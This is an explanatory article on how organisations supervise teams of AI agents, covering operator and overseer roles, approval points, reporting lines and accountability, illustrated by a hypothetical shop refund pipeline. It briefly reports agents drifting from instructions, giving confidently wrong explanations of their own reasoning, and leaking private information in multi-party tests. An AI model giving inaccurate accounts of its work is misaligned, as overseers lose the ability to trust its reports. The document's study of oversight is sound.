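# Human Operators and Overseers of AI Agent Teams: Supervision, Reporting Lines and Accountability

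## Agent pipelines and the people around them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, over several steps, toward a goal that someone else has set. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and stops, an agent asked to repair a web page opens the files, changes them, loads the page, reads the error message and tries again, often for many rounds before a person looks at anything. Organisations now run teams of agents that pass work to one another. People still have to decide what the team should do, notice when it goes wrong, stop it if necessary and answer for the result. A manager does most of this for human staff, but many organisations have yet to decide who does it for teams of agents.

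An agent pipeline is a sequence of tasks in which agents, and at some points people, pass work along until someone releases a result. Many pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits work among other agents and collects their results. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe planners, executors and evaluators inside such pipelines, and warn that communication between them can obscure critical information before a person sees any output.

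### One piece of work, from request to release

In this hypothetical example, an online shop has a small software team, and one of its engineers runs an orchestrator, four coding agents and a testing agent. The shop wants to let customers request a refund for part of an order from their account page. Customers currently have to write to the support desk to do this.

The engineer types the request in a few sentences and allows the agents to read the shop's code, change copies of it and run tests, but not to touch the live shop. The orchestrator splits the request into four jobs and writes a brief for each. A records agent changes the database so it can hold partial refunds. A payments agent writes the code that tells the payment company to send money back. A page agent builds the form the customer fills in, and an email agent writes the confirmation message. All four agents start at once.

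Partway through, the payments agent finds that the request does not mention delivery charges. It asks the orchestrator, which has no answer either and sends the question on to the engineer. Passing a question, problem or decision to someone with more authority is called escalation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which two agents need the same person at the same moment. The first is working on a report of daily sales and needs to know which time zone to use for each day. The second is writing a checkout and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused. An agent can sometimes find the answer by searching old records, which takes time and may fail, but sometimes only the person knows.

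The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that preserves every earlier version. When a coding agent finishes a change, it opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The pull request shows each added and deleted line beside the old text and describes what the change is for. The testing agent first runs automated tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do, and sends failures back to the coding agent responsible. The engineer then does a code review, which means checking that the change does what the request asked and breaks nothing else, looking for security holes, and approving the change, rejecting it or asking for revisions. Once the engineer has approved all four pull requests and the code has merged, an automatic step called the release copies it to the shop's servers.

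Faults can arise in the handover between agents. For example, the records agent stores a €12 refund as the number 12, but the payments agent treats every number it receives as cents, so the customer gets 12 cents. Each piece of code passes its own tests and each pull request looks correct on its own, but neither agent's brief mentioned the unit and neither agent asked. Mitchell and colleagues list this among the failures peculiar to teams of agents, where one agent does not supply information that another needs, or the other does not request it. A test that follows one refund through all four pieces of code would expose the fault, if the testing agent's brief calls for one. A careful reader comparing the two pull requests might also spot it.

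### Directing, overseeing, owning and answering

A human manager usually does several jobs at once, so people rarely distinguish between them in ordinary speech. With AI agents, these jobs become separate, and different people may do them.

Directing an agent means deciding what it should do and within what limits. The operator is the person who does this day to day, who sets tasks, grants permissions, answers questions and wants the output. How much the operator leaves the agent to decide varies a good deal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject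 got more work out of each instruction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the work of the company's own staff changes as they gain experience. They first carry out tasks that someone else has specified, then design the approach to a goal they are given, and at the most senior levels choose which problems are worth working on. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short in choosing goals. People therefore still do the directing at the top of the pipeline, while agents direct other agents lower down. In the shop, the engineer directs the orchestrator and the orchestrator directs the payments agent, whose brief no person wrote.

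Overseeing differs from operating. Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The overseer is responsible for noticing and limiting harm from the agents, and must have the authority to intervene or stop them. In the shop, the engineer is both operator and overseer, which Mitchell and colleagues regard as the common arrangement for users of agents. This is awkward because the engineer wants the refund feature finished but is also supposed to halt the agents when necessary.

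An accountable owner is the named person who must answer for what an agent or pipeline does, whether or not that person runs or watches it. In the shop, this could be the head of payments, who has never opened a session with an agent but decides whether the refund pipeline should exist, what it may spend and when to shut it down.

When customers write in about their 12 cents and the finance director asks how many are affected, somebody has to answer for the error by explaining it, putting it right and taking the consequences. If the shop named an owner beforehand, everyone knows whose job that is. Otherwise the questions will probably go to the engineer, whose name is on the approvals, even if the engineer had no say in whether agents should write payment code.

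A reporting line connects these jobs. It is the fixed relation that determines who directs an agent, who receives its reports and problems, and who is accountable for it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human overseer can be in the loop, where an action waits for a person's approval, or on the loop, where the action proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. The shop's engineer is in the loop for merges, because no code enters the repository until the engineer approves it. The team could change one setting so that a pull request merged automatically whenever the testing agent reported success. The engineer would then be on the loop, following the merges on a screen with the power to reverse them, while the agents and their tasks stayed the same.

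Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, for any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase to separate traditions. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses were used for further training. Someone who approves an agent's action today may be doing all three with one click, so a company that says it keeps a human in the loop has not said what that person is there to do.

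An approval stops a bad action only if the approver understands what is on the screen, and the work queued behind it waits until they decide. Watching doesn't delay the agents, but the watcher has to notice a fault before its effects spread and be able to undo them. Most pipelines combine the two. In the shop, the agents make hundreds of small edits to their own copies of the code without asking anyone, and only the merge waits for approval.

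How long an agent runs between stops also matters. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Ordinary sessions are shorter, but a person who returns after 45 minutes has many steps to catch up on.

### How widely organisations use agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey's definition of an agent is close to the one above: a system based on a foundation model (the broad class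 that includes language models) that acts in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously.

The 40 percent figure is based on what respondents said about their employers, and scaling agents in just one function was enough to count. In any single function, no more than 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling agents. The survey also did not measure the number of agents, so a firm with four and a firm with four thousand could both report that they are scaling.

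Anthropic's account of its own operations describes agent oversight at a very large scale. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies regularly disclose, among other things, how well they oversee their agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out the figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly 370 per second, which is too many for any workforce to approve one by one. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and people see a very small selection.

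In the same disclosure, Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that 26 percent of this work had reached that level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These are a company's figures about itself, drawn from internal records such as Slack messages, and an AI developer is very different from a typical employer. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor such measures.

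Output has also grown. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was processing 275 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, or more in four weeks than in all of 2025. People and simpler programs also make commits, and the total does not show how many came from agents. The Next Web also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

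Agents are used most in software engineering, and most of what researchers have measured about supervising them comes from that field. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) through Anthropic's public interface for developers. The headline overstates the figure, since about half of the calls served other purposes. Tinkoff and colleagues found that retailers and makers of consumer goods used agents most often in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers in supply chains and production.

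A pipeline that pays suppliers' invoices is structured much like the shop's: one agent reads the invoice, another matches it to an order, and a third prepares the payment. But it may lack a pull request. Long before agents arrived, programmers reviewed each other's changes and kept earlier versions they could restore. A payment or an email to a customer can't be restored to an earlier version, and the pipeline pauses for review only if someone builds that in. Findings about code review therefore apply to other work only if that work also pauses for a person and allows mistakes to be undone.

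### What an employee has and an agent lacks

An AI agent has an account, a set of permissions and written instructions, but it lacks the manager, contract and disciplinary process that an employee has. A manager gives an employee instructions and hears about problems. The contract fixes who the employer is and what the job covers, and the disciplinary process gives the employee a reason to take care and the employer a way to respond to failure. Warnings and pay cuts don't work on an agent, and whoever set it up may have moved to another team. People can rewrite its instructions, narrow its permissions, replace its model or switch it off, but someone has to be given that job.

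Personnel systems barely reflect the difference so far. A column in The Irish Times took up a question from a conference audience: if managers are paid more for managing more people, what happens to their pay when agents replace those people? Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the supply-chain software company Altana, answered that if everyone in a company manages agents, one could argue that everyone has management responsibilities and should be paid for them. By that reasoning, the shop's engineer manages six agents but lacks a manager's title, training and pay.

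The familiar rule that whoever uses a tool answers for what it does, as an accountant answers for a spreadsheet, works tolerably well for one person with one agent. It is harder to apply to a pipeline. The engineer used the orchestrator, but the orchestrator wrote the brief that left out the unit. The testing agent passed the code, and the head of payments may never have heard that agents were involved. The customer would still be short €11.88, although each of the people involved could truthfully say that the mistake was not theirs.

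## What the operator does and what the overseer does

In the refund example, one engineer was both operator and overseer. Suppose the shop now gives the overseer's job to a senior colleague from the payments team. The two of them could divide a run like this:

| Stage | Operator (the engineer) | Overseer (the colleague) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Sets the goal, writes the instructions and grants the permissions the job needs | Sets limits the engineer cannot loosen and decides which actions need approval |
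| During the run | Answers questions about the task and corrects misunderstandings | Watches for signs of harm and pauses or stops the agents |
| After the run | Checks that the result does what the request asked, and sends it back if not | Checks what else the change could damage, and approves, delays or refuses the release |

Both people inspect the code and can stop the agents, but for different reasons. The engineer stops an agent that has misunderstood the request or keeps repeating a failed step. The colleague stops one that could lose customers' money, even if the work is on schedule.

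The operator and the overseer are most likely to disagree about permissions. The payments agent could test its code faster with access to the live payment account, so the engineer, as operator, has a reason to grant it, while the colleague, as overseer, has a reason to insist on a dummy account. Agents' questions also need to go to the right person. The engineer can answer whether a partial refund includes delivery charges, because that depends on what the shop wants. The colleague should decide whether an agent may send a real refund as a test.

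People who run agents tend to think of control as limits and permissions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, analysed 698 discussion threads from two Reddit forums in January and early February 2026. On r/openclaw, where people set up and run their own agents, control meant permissions, boundaries on what an agent could execute, and ways to undo its actions. On r/moltbook, a forum about a social network where agents post and people mostly watch, it meant whether to trust what the agents posted and who was responsible for it. The method was coarse, since a statistical model sorted the threads into three topics and a single analyst decided what each topic was about. Still, the two forums differed widely, and a company that promises "human control" could mean either limits on what agents do or trust and responsibility for what they say.

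### Other meanings of "operator"

Two other uses of "operator" are common, and both usually refer to an organisation instead of the person at the controls. Anthropic uses the word for those who build products on its programming interface, as distinct from the products' end users. If the shop ran a Claude-based customer-service chatbot on its website, it would be the operator, and a customer asking about a refund would be the user.

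The EU's AI Act defines "operator" much more broadly. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an operator can be a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the category is this broad so that the Act can set common rules for everyone in the chain as well as separate duties for each role. An organisation that holds several roles at once must meet the obligations of all of them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 83* explains.

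Under these definitions, the shop is a deployer, and possibly also a provider if it built the pipeline and runs it under its own name. The engineer, who uses the agents on the shop's behalf, is probably neither. The Act mentions "users", but RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator, does not list them as actors. So the shop's lawyer and engineer could agree that "the operator is responsible" when the lawyer means the company and the engineer thinks it means the engineer.

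### A scale from operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "operator" for one end of a five-level scale that grades an agent by how much its user has to do. It illustrates each level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who drafts a plan and divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes but cannot edit its work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password, or requires permission for a consequential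 action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

On this scale, the shop's engineer is mostly an approver, and briefly a consultant when the question about delivery charges comes up. In the sense used here, though, the engineer would be the operator at all five levels, because the engineer still sets the task and wants the result. Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses an agent's level and that ability doesn't dictate it, since the developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action.

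*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The labels are easy to confuse with those of an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside the five levels. The earlier labels describe the AI, so a "consultant" is the AI in that scheme but the person in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

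The scale does not include a separate overseer. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. The payments agent's user is therefore the orchestrator. If the orchestrator approved each of the payments agent's actions, that agent would be at level 4 even though no person had approved anything. The scale measures how often an agent has to consult its user, but not whether that user has any reason to refuse. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop level 4 approvers from approving everything automatically.

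### What each role needs

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) separates the two roles. It maps who sends what to whom in order to find ways an attacker could sabotage human oversight. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive outputs. Oversight personnel receive data on how the system is running and have the right to intervene in it. Oversight personnel report to a superior, who gives them instructions, and users can also report problems to them directly. In one example, the user is a patient talking to a mental-health chatbot, while an overseer monitors the conversation for danger signs such as talk of suicide.

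Ditz and colleagues take four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier research. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the system to recognise a failure and to foresee what an intervention would do. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does. Self-control means being fit and free to act, which exhaustion or a threat can prevent. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job for the right reasons. The shop's engineer has causal power over merges and probably a fair amount of epistemic access. Fitting intentions are harder to guarantee, because the engineer also has a feature to deliver.

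Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn such requirements into questions an organisation can check. Does the relevant information reach the overseer in time? Can the overseer pick it out and interpret it correctly? Does the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act? Is there an intervention that would work and whose drawbacks are acceptable?

In the shop, the overseer would need to see the briefs of both the records agent and the payments agent, know that the payment code counts in cents, and be able to hold back the release. The operator needs to know what customers and the support desk want, have the authority to set tasks and grant permissions within the overseer's limits, and regularly receive test results and questions from the agents.

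Gaube and colleagues divide the work into a task layer, where people and AI do the job, and an oversight layer, where people monitor the job and intervene. Oversight can be real-time, where people monitor single outputs; systemic, where engineers look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system; or compliance-based, where officers check the system against regulations. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes works in both layers.

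Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control as one of their worked examples. Each front-line controller guides aircraft through one sector of airspace, with AI tools that forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend new flight paths. Controllers oversee the tools as part of their ordinary work, because they must accept, change or override each recommendation. A shift supervisor monitors the tools and the controllers' workload across several sectors, and merges or splits sectors when the load is uneven. Either the controller or the supervisor can disable a malfunctioning tool. Gaube and colleagues warn that this arrangement could fail if the controller and supervisor are unclear about who is responsible for what, or if controllers have too much to do.

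The arrangement carries over to agent teams only in part. A controller's main task is to keep aircraft safely apart, so doing the task and overseeing the tool have much the same goal, whereas the engineer's task is to finish a feature. The shop also has nobody in the supervisor's position to notice if the engineer is overloaded. But agents can wait, unlike aircraft in flight, so their overseer has more time to think.

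Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four fields: air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed gaps in responsibility, but they did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors. They also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need built-in restrictions before deployment.

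### How 17 developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee AI agents. The three researchers, all at Microsoft, conducted the interviews in July and August 2025, and each lasted about an hour. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, on separate teams. All 17 used agents at least weekly for professional work, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The developers ran the agents they oversaw, so the interviews describe oversight by operators.

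Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight work. The first, which they call a priori control, is setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions in the repository and considered it the most important asset. A third used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did, and one was using an agent that another team had set up.

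The next step is co-planning, in which the developer and agent work out an approach and break the job into small pieces that the developer can test separately. One developer learned to do this after leaving an agent to work alone. The agent made an important technical decision in one part of the project and a different one elsewhere hours later, so the parts no longer fitted together. Developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give, since an agent can miss requirements that a human colleague would take for granted.

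The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could wait for the result. Correcting an agent midway worked poorly. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

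The developers talked most about post hoc review, or checking the work after the agent has finished. How thoroughly they checked depended on what was at stake. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues at meetings relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another, building a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". The developers found reviewing harder because they had not written the code, and after each correction they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else.

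To get through the reviewing, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One read the plan and the final result and ignored everything in between. Yet developers in the same study complained that agents wandered off from their instructions.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several added that this depends on the quality of the tests. In the shop, each piece of the refund code passed its own tests.
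- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd. An explanation can mislead, though. One developer reckoned that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and took their agreement as reassurance, although two agents can make the same mistake.

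Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed among themselves about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They decided that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary, and argue that no user can follow everything an agent does. They may be right, but the interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through.

A sample of 17 can show that these practices exist and why people adopt them, but not how common they are. The developers described their own habits, and nobody watched them work or counted the errors they missed. Most came from a single company that sells coding agents and gives its staff generous access to them, so cost hardly affected how they oversaw their agents. The five from other companies described similar experiences, which is slight evidence that the findings extend beyond that company. The interviewers asked specifically about what happened before,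 during and after a run, which Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge shaped their four categories.

The interviews are also more than a year old. Waiting for the result is sensible when an agent has a small job of a few minutes, but riskier when it works for 45 minutes without stopping. Outside software, a team whose agents pay invoices may have no test suite or display of every changed line, so it would have to rely more on skimming and trust. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble than these developers did, which is plausible but untested.

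### One person or two

The operator benefits when the agents finish their work, but the overseer must be willing to delay or refuse that work. When one person does both jobs, checking takes time away from getting things done. One of the developers described critiquing every step an agent takes as "not scalable if I have to move fast".

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI output quickly. In their hiring case, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The manager is responsible for doing this quickly, and time-to-hire is one measure of success. The same manager is also supposed to check whether each applicant's score is sound, since poor audio and a first language other than English can both lower it unfairly. Rejecting a score means assessing that applicant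 from scratch, so a manager who is behind schedule may find fewer reasons to doubt the scores, even without being careless or dishonest.

There are still good arguments for combining the roles. The operator knows what the request meant, what instructions the agents received and where they tend to go wrong. Two of the four forms of oversight in the Microsoft interviews happen before the agent starts, while the operator is writing those instructions, so a separate overseer who arrived only for the final review would miss them. A separate overseer also needs a salary and time to catch up, which delays the work. People are also bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, which is a problem for an overseer who only watches. Adding a second overseer can make the first less careful. In the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each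 leave the problem to the other.

But the operator's advantage is smaller than it used to be. A programmer who writes code by hand usually understands it better than any reviewer. The developers in the Microsoft study had not written theirs, and one called their own understanding of it very superficial. They knew what they had asked for, which helps a great deal in judging whether the agent delivered it, but much less in finding what else the code might break. In the shop, a colleague from payments who had never seen the request might spot the confusion between euros and cents sooner than the engineer.

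None of this research compares the errors missed by one person doing both jobs with those missed by two people, so the choice has to depend on the likely harm. One person is probably enough for a prototype, or for any work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The case for a second person is much stronger when a mistake would cost customers money or could not be undone. The second person doesn't have to watch the whole run. The payments colleague could set the limits on the payment account beforehand, keep the power to block the release, and leave the rest to the engineer. It would be a mistake to judge that colleague by how many features the shop releases.

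## Whom an agent reports to in an organisation

Three weeks after the refund feature goes live, a clerk on the shop's support desk notices that customers are getting refunds of 12 cents instead of €12. The engineer who ran the agents is on holiday, and the colleague who oversaw the release has gone back to other work. If a human programmer had written the payment code, somebody in the shop would know which manager to ring, but the payments agent isn't listed in the staff directory.

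With a reporting line, the clerk would know whom to tell about the problem. That person must also be able to take the refund feature offline and withdraw the agents' access to the code before they build anything else on the mistake.

### How often the line is missing

The survey behind Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) comes closest to the clerk's situation. HR Dive reports that Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) in the United States and Britain in August 2025. A third of them said they did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*.

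That figure needs some care, because Asana's own web summary of the survey does not include it and other press coverage says a third of respondents were unsure about something different, which was who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. In that coverage, 22 percent of workers held the end user responsible, 20 percent the IT team and 9 percent the agent's creator, while a third said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know who was. If both accounts describe the same answers, the survey measured doubt about blame, which isn't quite the clerk's problem, since the clerk could ring the IT help desk without believing that IT had caused the fault.

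Asana's summary shows that few companies settle in advance which tasks belong to people and which to AI. Among "AI Scalers", the companies that redesign their work around AI, 33 percent had clear agreements about this, compared with 13 percent of the rest.

ITPro also cites a 2025 report from Wharton, the American business school, which found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. This measures something different from the Asana figure, which ITPro uses it to support. Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't ensure that the clerk has someone to call, and a company may have a careful owner for every agent without such an officer.

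Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 people, from directors to chief executives and other top executives, in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 21 percent said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, although 74 percent planned to deploy agents within two years. Respondents were rating their own companies, so the 21 percent figure is probably too high. However, the other 79 percent may include some whose companies have named a person responsible for each agent but lack good monitoring.

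Salesforce and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,132 knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand about using AI autonomously. The most common top concern, named by 38 percent, was a lack of accountability for AI mistakes. Over a third were already giving agents specific tasks to carry out independently.

Three of these four sponsors sell software or advice to companies with this problem, so they have a reason to emphasise it. None of the figures measures how many working agents have a named person responsible for them. The Asana, Wharton and Deloitte findings date from 2025, before the growth in agent use that McKinsey recorded in 2026, and the share of companies without a reporting line could have risen or fallen since. But the samples cover office work in general, so the uncertainty isn't limited to software teams.

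### Singapore's division of duties

On 22 January 2026 in Davos, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced official guidance on dividing the responsibility. Her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the guidance, revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

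IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides duties within an organisation among four groups. Board members, executives and department heads decide what the organisation will use agents for, which data the agents may access and how problems should be escalated. Product teams build the agents, test them, monitor them after release and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users must follow the rules, attend training and promptly report bugs and other problems.

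The clerk, who works with the refund system's output, is probably a user in this sense and was right to try to report the fault. The list of duties doesn't specify who should receive the report, which depends on the process the shop's leaders were supposed to set up. IMDA offers the division of duties as an illustration, since companies differ in structure, and leaves each company to fill in the names.

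In one case study, PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses three agents to draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. A technology risk team assesses the risks and advises on controls. The company's AI Factory builds the agents and manages updates, so that users don't have to deal with changes in the underlying model. The staff who use a draft must check and approve it before anyone relies on it.

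PwC has one accountable owner for the whole use case, not one for each of the three agents. This is sensible because the agents work largely in sequence on the same draft, and a reader who finds a mistake usually can't tell which agent introduced it. The arrangement is less risky than the shop's, however, because a specialist reads every draft, whereas the shop's code sends money to customers. The case study doesn't report how many errors the arrangement has caught.

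The framework is less strict about individual agents. It recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and tying that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Only the second option leads directly to a person. If the payments agent's record lists the orchestrator, the clerk has to look up the orchestrator's record too, and a record that lists only "Payments" doesn't give the clerk anyone's name.

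Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, are stricter. They recommend linking each agent's identity to a named owner who is operationally accountable and oversees how the agent is configured and how it behaves. They describe three ways in which an organisation can identify the agent at fault and still fail to find the person behind it:

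- The agent works through an account that several people share, or that belongs to nobody.
- The agent serves several people, but the records don't show who asked for each task.
- The organisation's identity system never linked the agent to an owner.

Reid and colleagues regard all three as control failures that existing technical standards can fix. IMDA is less confident. It points out that current identity systems usually assume a single individual, and work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates further agents. The two positions are compatible if they concern different parts of the job. Existing tools can easily record that the head of payments owns the payments agent, but it is much harder to work out what that agent may do for four different people while it hands part of the work to another agent.

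### Five places to put the line

A company that wants an agent to report to a named person has several candidates, and the simplest is the employee who launched it. Jared Spataro, a marketing chief at Microsoft, calls this person the "agent boss", someone who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. He cites figures, repeated by ITPro, showing that 36 percent of business leaders expect their teams to be managing agents within five years. The launcher knows the agent's instructions, can change them and is usually the first to notice when it gets stuck. IMDA's rule that people shouldn't give an agent more access than they have themselves also limits what the agent can do.

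This arrangement fails when the employee changes jobs. If the agent uses the employee's own login, it stops when IT closes the account, and so does any work that depends on it. If it uses a shared login, it keeps running after the only person who understood it has left. Reid and colleagues advise against both kinds of login and recommend giving the agent its own account, but someone still has to take over the agent.

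The manager of the business process, here the head of payments, is a more durable choice because responsibility for the agents stays with the post when a new head arrives. This manager can tell whether a refund is correct and has to deal with the consequences if it isn't. PwC's use case owner is in much the same position. But agents don't always stay inside one process. The records agent changes a database that the shipping and accounts departments also use, and the email agent writes to customers on behalf of the support desk. The head of payments could approve a change that suits refunds but causes trouble for the other departments. Process managers also have targets to meet, so they share some of the operator's reluctance to stop the agents.

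A central IT or AI team copes better with agents that work across departments. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system, so that the organisation knows which agents it has, notices odd behaviour and removes identities it no longer needs. The central team can usually cut off an agent's access without asking another department, but it is less able to judge the agent's work. To the IT team, the refund code appears to be running perfectly, because the payment company accepts every instruction to send 12 cents. If all reports go to the central team, the clerk's message may sit in a queue with other IT requests until somebody who understands refunds reads it.

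Human resources is a less obvious candidate, though some software companies are starting to treat it as one. Workday's *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025), a press release from a maker of personnel software, describes the company's platform as a way to manage people, money and agents. HR departments know who reports to whom and learn early when somebody is leaving, so they could require all departing employees to hand over any agents before their last day. This would remove much of the turnover problem. But HR departments are badly placed to direct an agent or investigate its faults.

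Listing agents beside staff can also change how staff behave. Fortune (2026) describes research by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on putting AI systems on the organisation chart, in which workers reported 7 percent more concern about AI replacing their roles and 10 percent less trust in how their company would use it. BCG's Kropp doesn't advise against the practice, but argues that companies should expect the change in behaviour and define the agents' roles clearly, so that employees still take responsibility for their own mistakes, including mistakes in using AI. An internal register of agents and their owners would help the clerk as much as a place on the chart, and needn't present the agents as colleagues.

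The last candidate is a separate risk function, such as the office that checks a bank's lending. It doesn't depend on the agents' output, so it can order a halt without missing its own targets. It can also look across departments. But it is removed from the agents' daily work, tends to hear about problems late, and may lack the power to act. At PwC, the technology risk team supports the assessment and advises on controls, while the use case owner remains accountable.

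Agents that serve several people cause difficulty whoever they report to. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train most language models to serve one user at a time, so the models don't reliably track who may see which information. They cite tests in which models summarised meetings among several parties and leaked private information in roughly 40 percent of cases, even with explicit privacy instructions. If the email agent worked for both payments and personnel, it would need one owner for its overall configuration and a record of who requested each job. Without that record, the owner would have to answer for instructions that somebody else gave.

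For the shop's records, payments, page and email agents, the five arrangements would work out like this:

| The line runs to | Who directs the four agents | Whom the clerk tells | Who can withdraw their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who launched them | The engineer | The engineer, who is on holiday | The engineer |
| The head of payments | The engineer, within limits set by the head | The head of payments | IT, at the head's request |
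| The central IT team | The engineer for tasks, IT for permissions | The IT help desk | IT |
| Human resources | The engineer | An HR officer, who passes the message on | IT, at HR's request |
| The risk office | The engineer | The risk officer | The risk officer, if the shop grants that power |

In every row, the engineer sets the tasks through the orchestrator. The arrangements differ mainly in who hears about problems and how many people must act before the agents stop.

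No published comparison shows which of these works best, and a company can combine them. For the shop, the head of payments seems best placed to own the pipeline and receive complaints about it, with a named deputy for holidays. IT could keep the register and the power to cut off all the agents at once, and a risk officer could have the right to demand that IT use that power. The departments that share the customer database should have a say over the records agent. The clerk would then need to check only the register, which would list one owner and one deputy for the whole refund pipeline.

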